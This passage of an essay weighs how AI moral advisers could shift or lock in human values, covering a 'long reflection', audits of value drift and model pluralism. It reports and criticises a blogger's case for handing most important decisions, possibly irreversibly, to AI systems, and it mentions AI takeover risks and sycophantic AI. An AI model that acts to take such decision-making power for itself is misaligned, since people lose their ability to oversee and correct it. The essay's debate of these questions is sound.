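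Disagreement also helps people examine their own values. Forethought points out that a dictator might hear only from flatterers and sycophantic AI, whereas even 10 or 100 powerholders with different outlooks could challenge one another. Most of this benefit would disappear if they all relied on the same adviser, which gave them all the same arguments.

### How long people need to reflect

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would take its time to work out what it values. In 2018 he suggested that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on it. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some thinkers now believe AI could shorten this to weeks or months.

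Torges thinks this confuses learning with becoming. AI can greatly speed up learning because it can find evidence and arguments faster than people can. Becoming means changing one's values, which takes more than being told what they would become. Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that he would give up his desire for revenge if he reflected for 20 years. He still wants revenge today. To lose the desire, he would have to go through some of the experience and practice that would change him, which Torges thinks takes time on the scale of a human life.

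If Torges is right, a rapid change in a whole population's values would be suspicious. People might be deferring to the AI, or repeating its conclusions, without coming to care about anything new. This distinction between deferring and adopting new values may be too sharp, since people do sometimes change their values after a single conversation or book. But it is still a good reason to continue moral inquiry after people quickly agree.

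### Handing decisions to AI

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of moral error. Almost every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, so it would be very surprising if ours were an exception. People also tend to ignore moral arguments that require large sacrifices. Over long periods, human values will either stay as they are, which would preserve our mistakes, or drift in directions that nobody chose. Bentham's Bulldog therefore prefers to give most important decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their minds when they find better arguments.

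Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before handing over power that the systems are not deceiving them, are much more intelligent than people and good at philosophy, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, perhaps by running a company. If people hand over power early, there should be a legal process for taking it back. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the handover might still be irreversible, but argues that leaving people in charge is also risky because they have often locked in harmful institutions.

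This is a serious challenge to anyone who assumes that human control keeps values open. Its weakness is that people with today's values would have to decide which systems were wise enough. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI had become better than the best of them. But many educated people in the eighteenth century would have rated a machine highly if it defended slavery eloquently, and poorly if it called for immediate abolition. Torges similarly notes that an adviser can say what each possible AI system would do with power, but someone still has to choose between them.

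The argument also depends on careful reasoners moving towards the right answer, or at least a reasonable compromise. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues question the assumption that rational agents who talked for long enough would agree on one ethics. They worry that AI systems built on this assumption would overlook lasting moral differences and provoke resistance.

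Bentham's Bulldog suggests guarding against a power grab by requiring the leading models from several companies to agree before they act. That would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), discussing moral dilemmas in groups made language models more utilitarian than they were alone. Several models could therefore agree because they share a bias.

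### Questions instead of answers

Process-directed tools seem safer because they leave the conclusion to the user. MacAskill similarly told Wiblin that he prefers AI with "prosocial drives", such as encouraging people to consider others and reflect on their values, but that it should not promote a particular moral view. Conlon and Schwardmann found that opinions converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts, but not when it asked more questions.

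But people who make up their own minds may still let the adviser decide which questions matter. A Socratic adviser trained on the letters and opinions of eighteenth-century planters might ask one of them whether he feeds the people he has enslaved well enough, whether he punishes them fairly, and what he owes his own family. He could reflect honestly on every question, yet the adviser might never ask whether one person may own another. Thousands of planters using it could reach different conclusions about food and punishment and still all make the same mistake about slavery.

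The brief shift in values caused by Rahman and colleagues' "thinking partners" suggests that a modern tool could have similar blind spots that neither its makers nor its users would notice. A process-directed tool therefore reduces the danger of lock-in but doesn't remove it. It reduces the danger most when users state their own view first and can raise considerations the tool has missed.

### What could keep values open

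Several independent AI companies are a good protection against a takeover. MacAskill argues similarly that any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because a war or an economic crisis could affect them all at once.

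Having more AI companies would do less to keep people's opinions varied if the companies' models were alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people's writing styles became more alike even when they used models from different companies. The think tank R Street argues in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* for policies that ensure the greatest possible diversity of models. Such policies would have to encourage companies to train their models differently, not just increase the number of companies.

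Another possibility is to give everyone a personal adviser. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when personalised assistants would preserve differences in how people write. But Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. For example, a fanatic whose adviser had adapted to him would be in an echo chamber of his own.

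Tools could instead confront people with opposing views, as CONSIDER does. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, and that several assistants with different roles may show them a wider range but risk distracting them. The arguments would have to come from people who hold the opposing views, or at least be ones those people would recognise as their own, because an opponent invented by the same model might omit the points that the model usually misses.

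Regular audits could detect a slow drift in users' values. A company could randomly give some users a different version of its chatbot, survey both groups every few months, and publish how much the average and spread of their values had changed. Suppose one version moved people by 0.02 standard deviations a month. By a standard calculation, detecting a single month's shift would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is too many for most universities but easy for a company with a billion users. If the shift continued unnoticed at that rate, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations in five years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

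User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for such audits. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people gave higher ratings to conversations that could lead them to act against their own values or believe something false. But even a good audit can only show that values have changed. An audit of British opinion during the campaign against the slave trade would have shown a large drift, and reversing it would have been a mistake.

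Companies can make changes to their models reversible by keeping old versions, along with text that people wrote before chatbots were common, but they cannot restore their users' earlier values in the same way. A better safeguard would be to introduce a moral adviser slowly and leave some communities out for years, so that people whose values it had not shaped could still object to the results. But leaving a community out could also mean failing to reach someone there who is planning an attack.

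### The price of a stronger effect

An effect strong and uniform enough to greatly reduce catastrophic risk would also be enough to lock values in. In the earlier bell-curve example, an adviser that made everyone 0.2 standard deviations less willing to do harm reduced the number of dangerous people by more than 60 per cent. One such shift would not lock anything in, because people would still differ as much as before. But whoever could produce it could probably repeat it with another value. Ten shifts of that size would put the average person where only the top 2 per cent are today.

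The effect would also have to last. If a change in values were durable enough to restrain someone who can make a weapon, however hard he tried to argue himself out of it, it would also be durable enough to prevent people from correcting a mistaken value. An appeal that wears off within a few months carries little risk of locking in a mistake, but it would not restrain him for long.

The trade-off is less severe when the change is brief or narrow. Making a leader more patient for two weeks doesn't lock in anyone's values for centuries. Nearly every moral tradition condemns killing most of humanity, so making that one prohibition permanent would carry very little risk of preserving a mistake. But people who reject the prohibition often do so because of their other beliefs. To change the radical environmentalist's mind, an adviser might have to change how he weighs human lives against animal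 lives, and most people today may be badly mistaken about that question.
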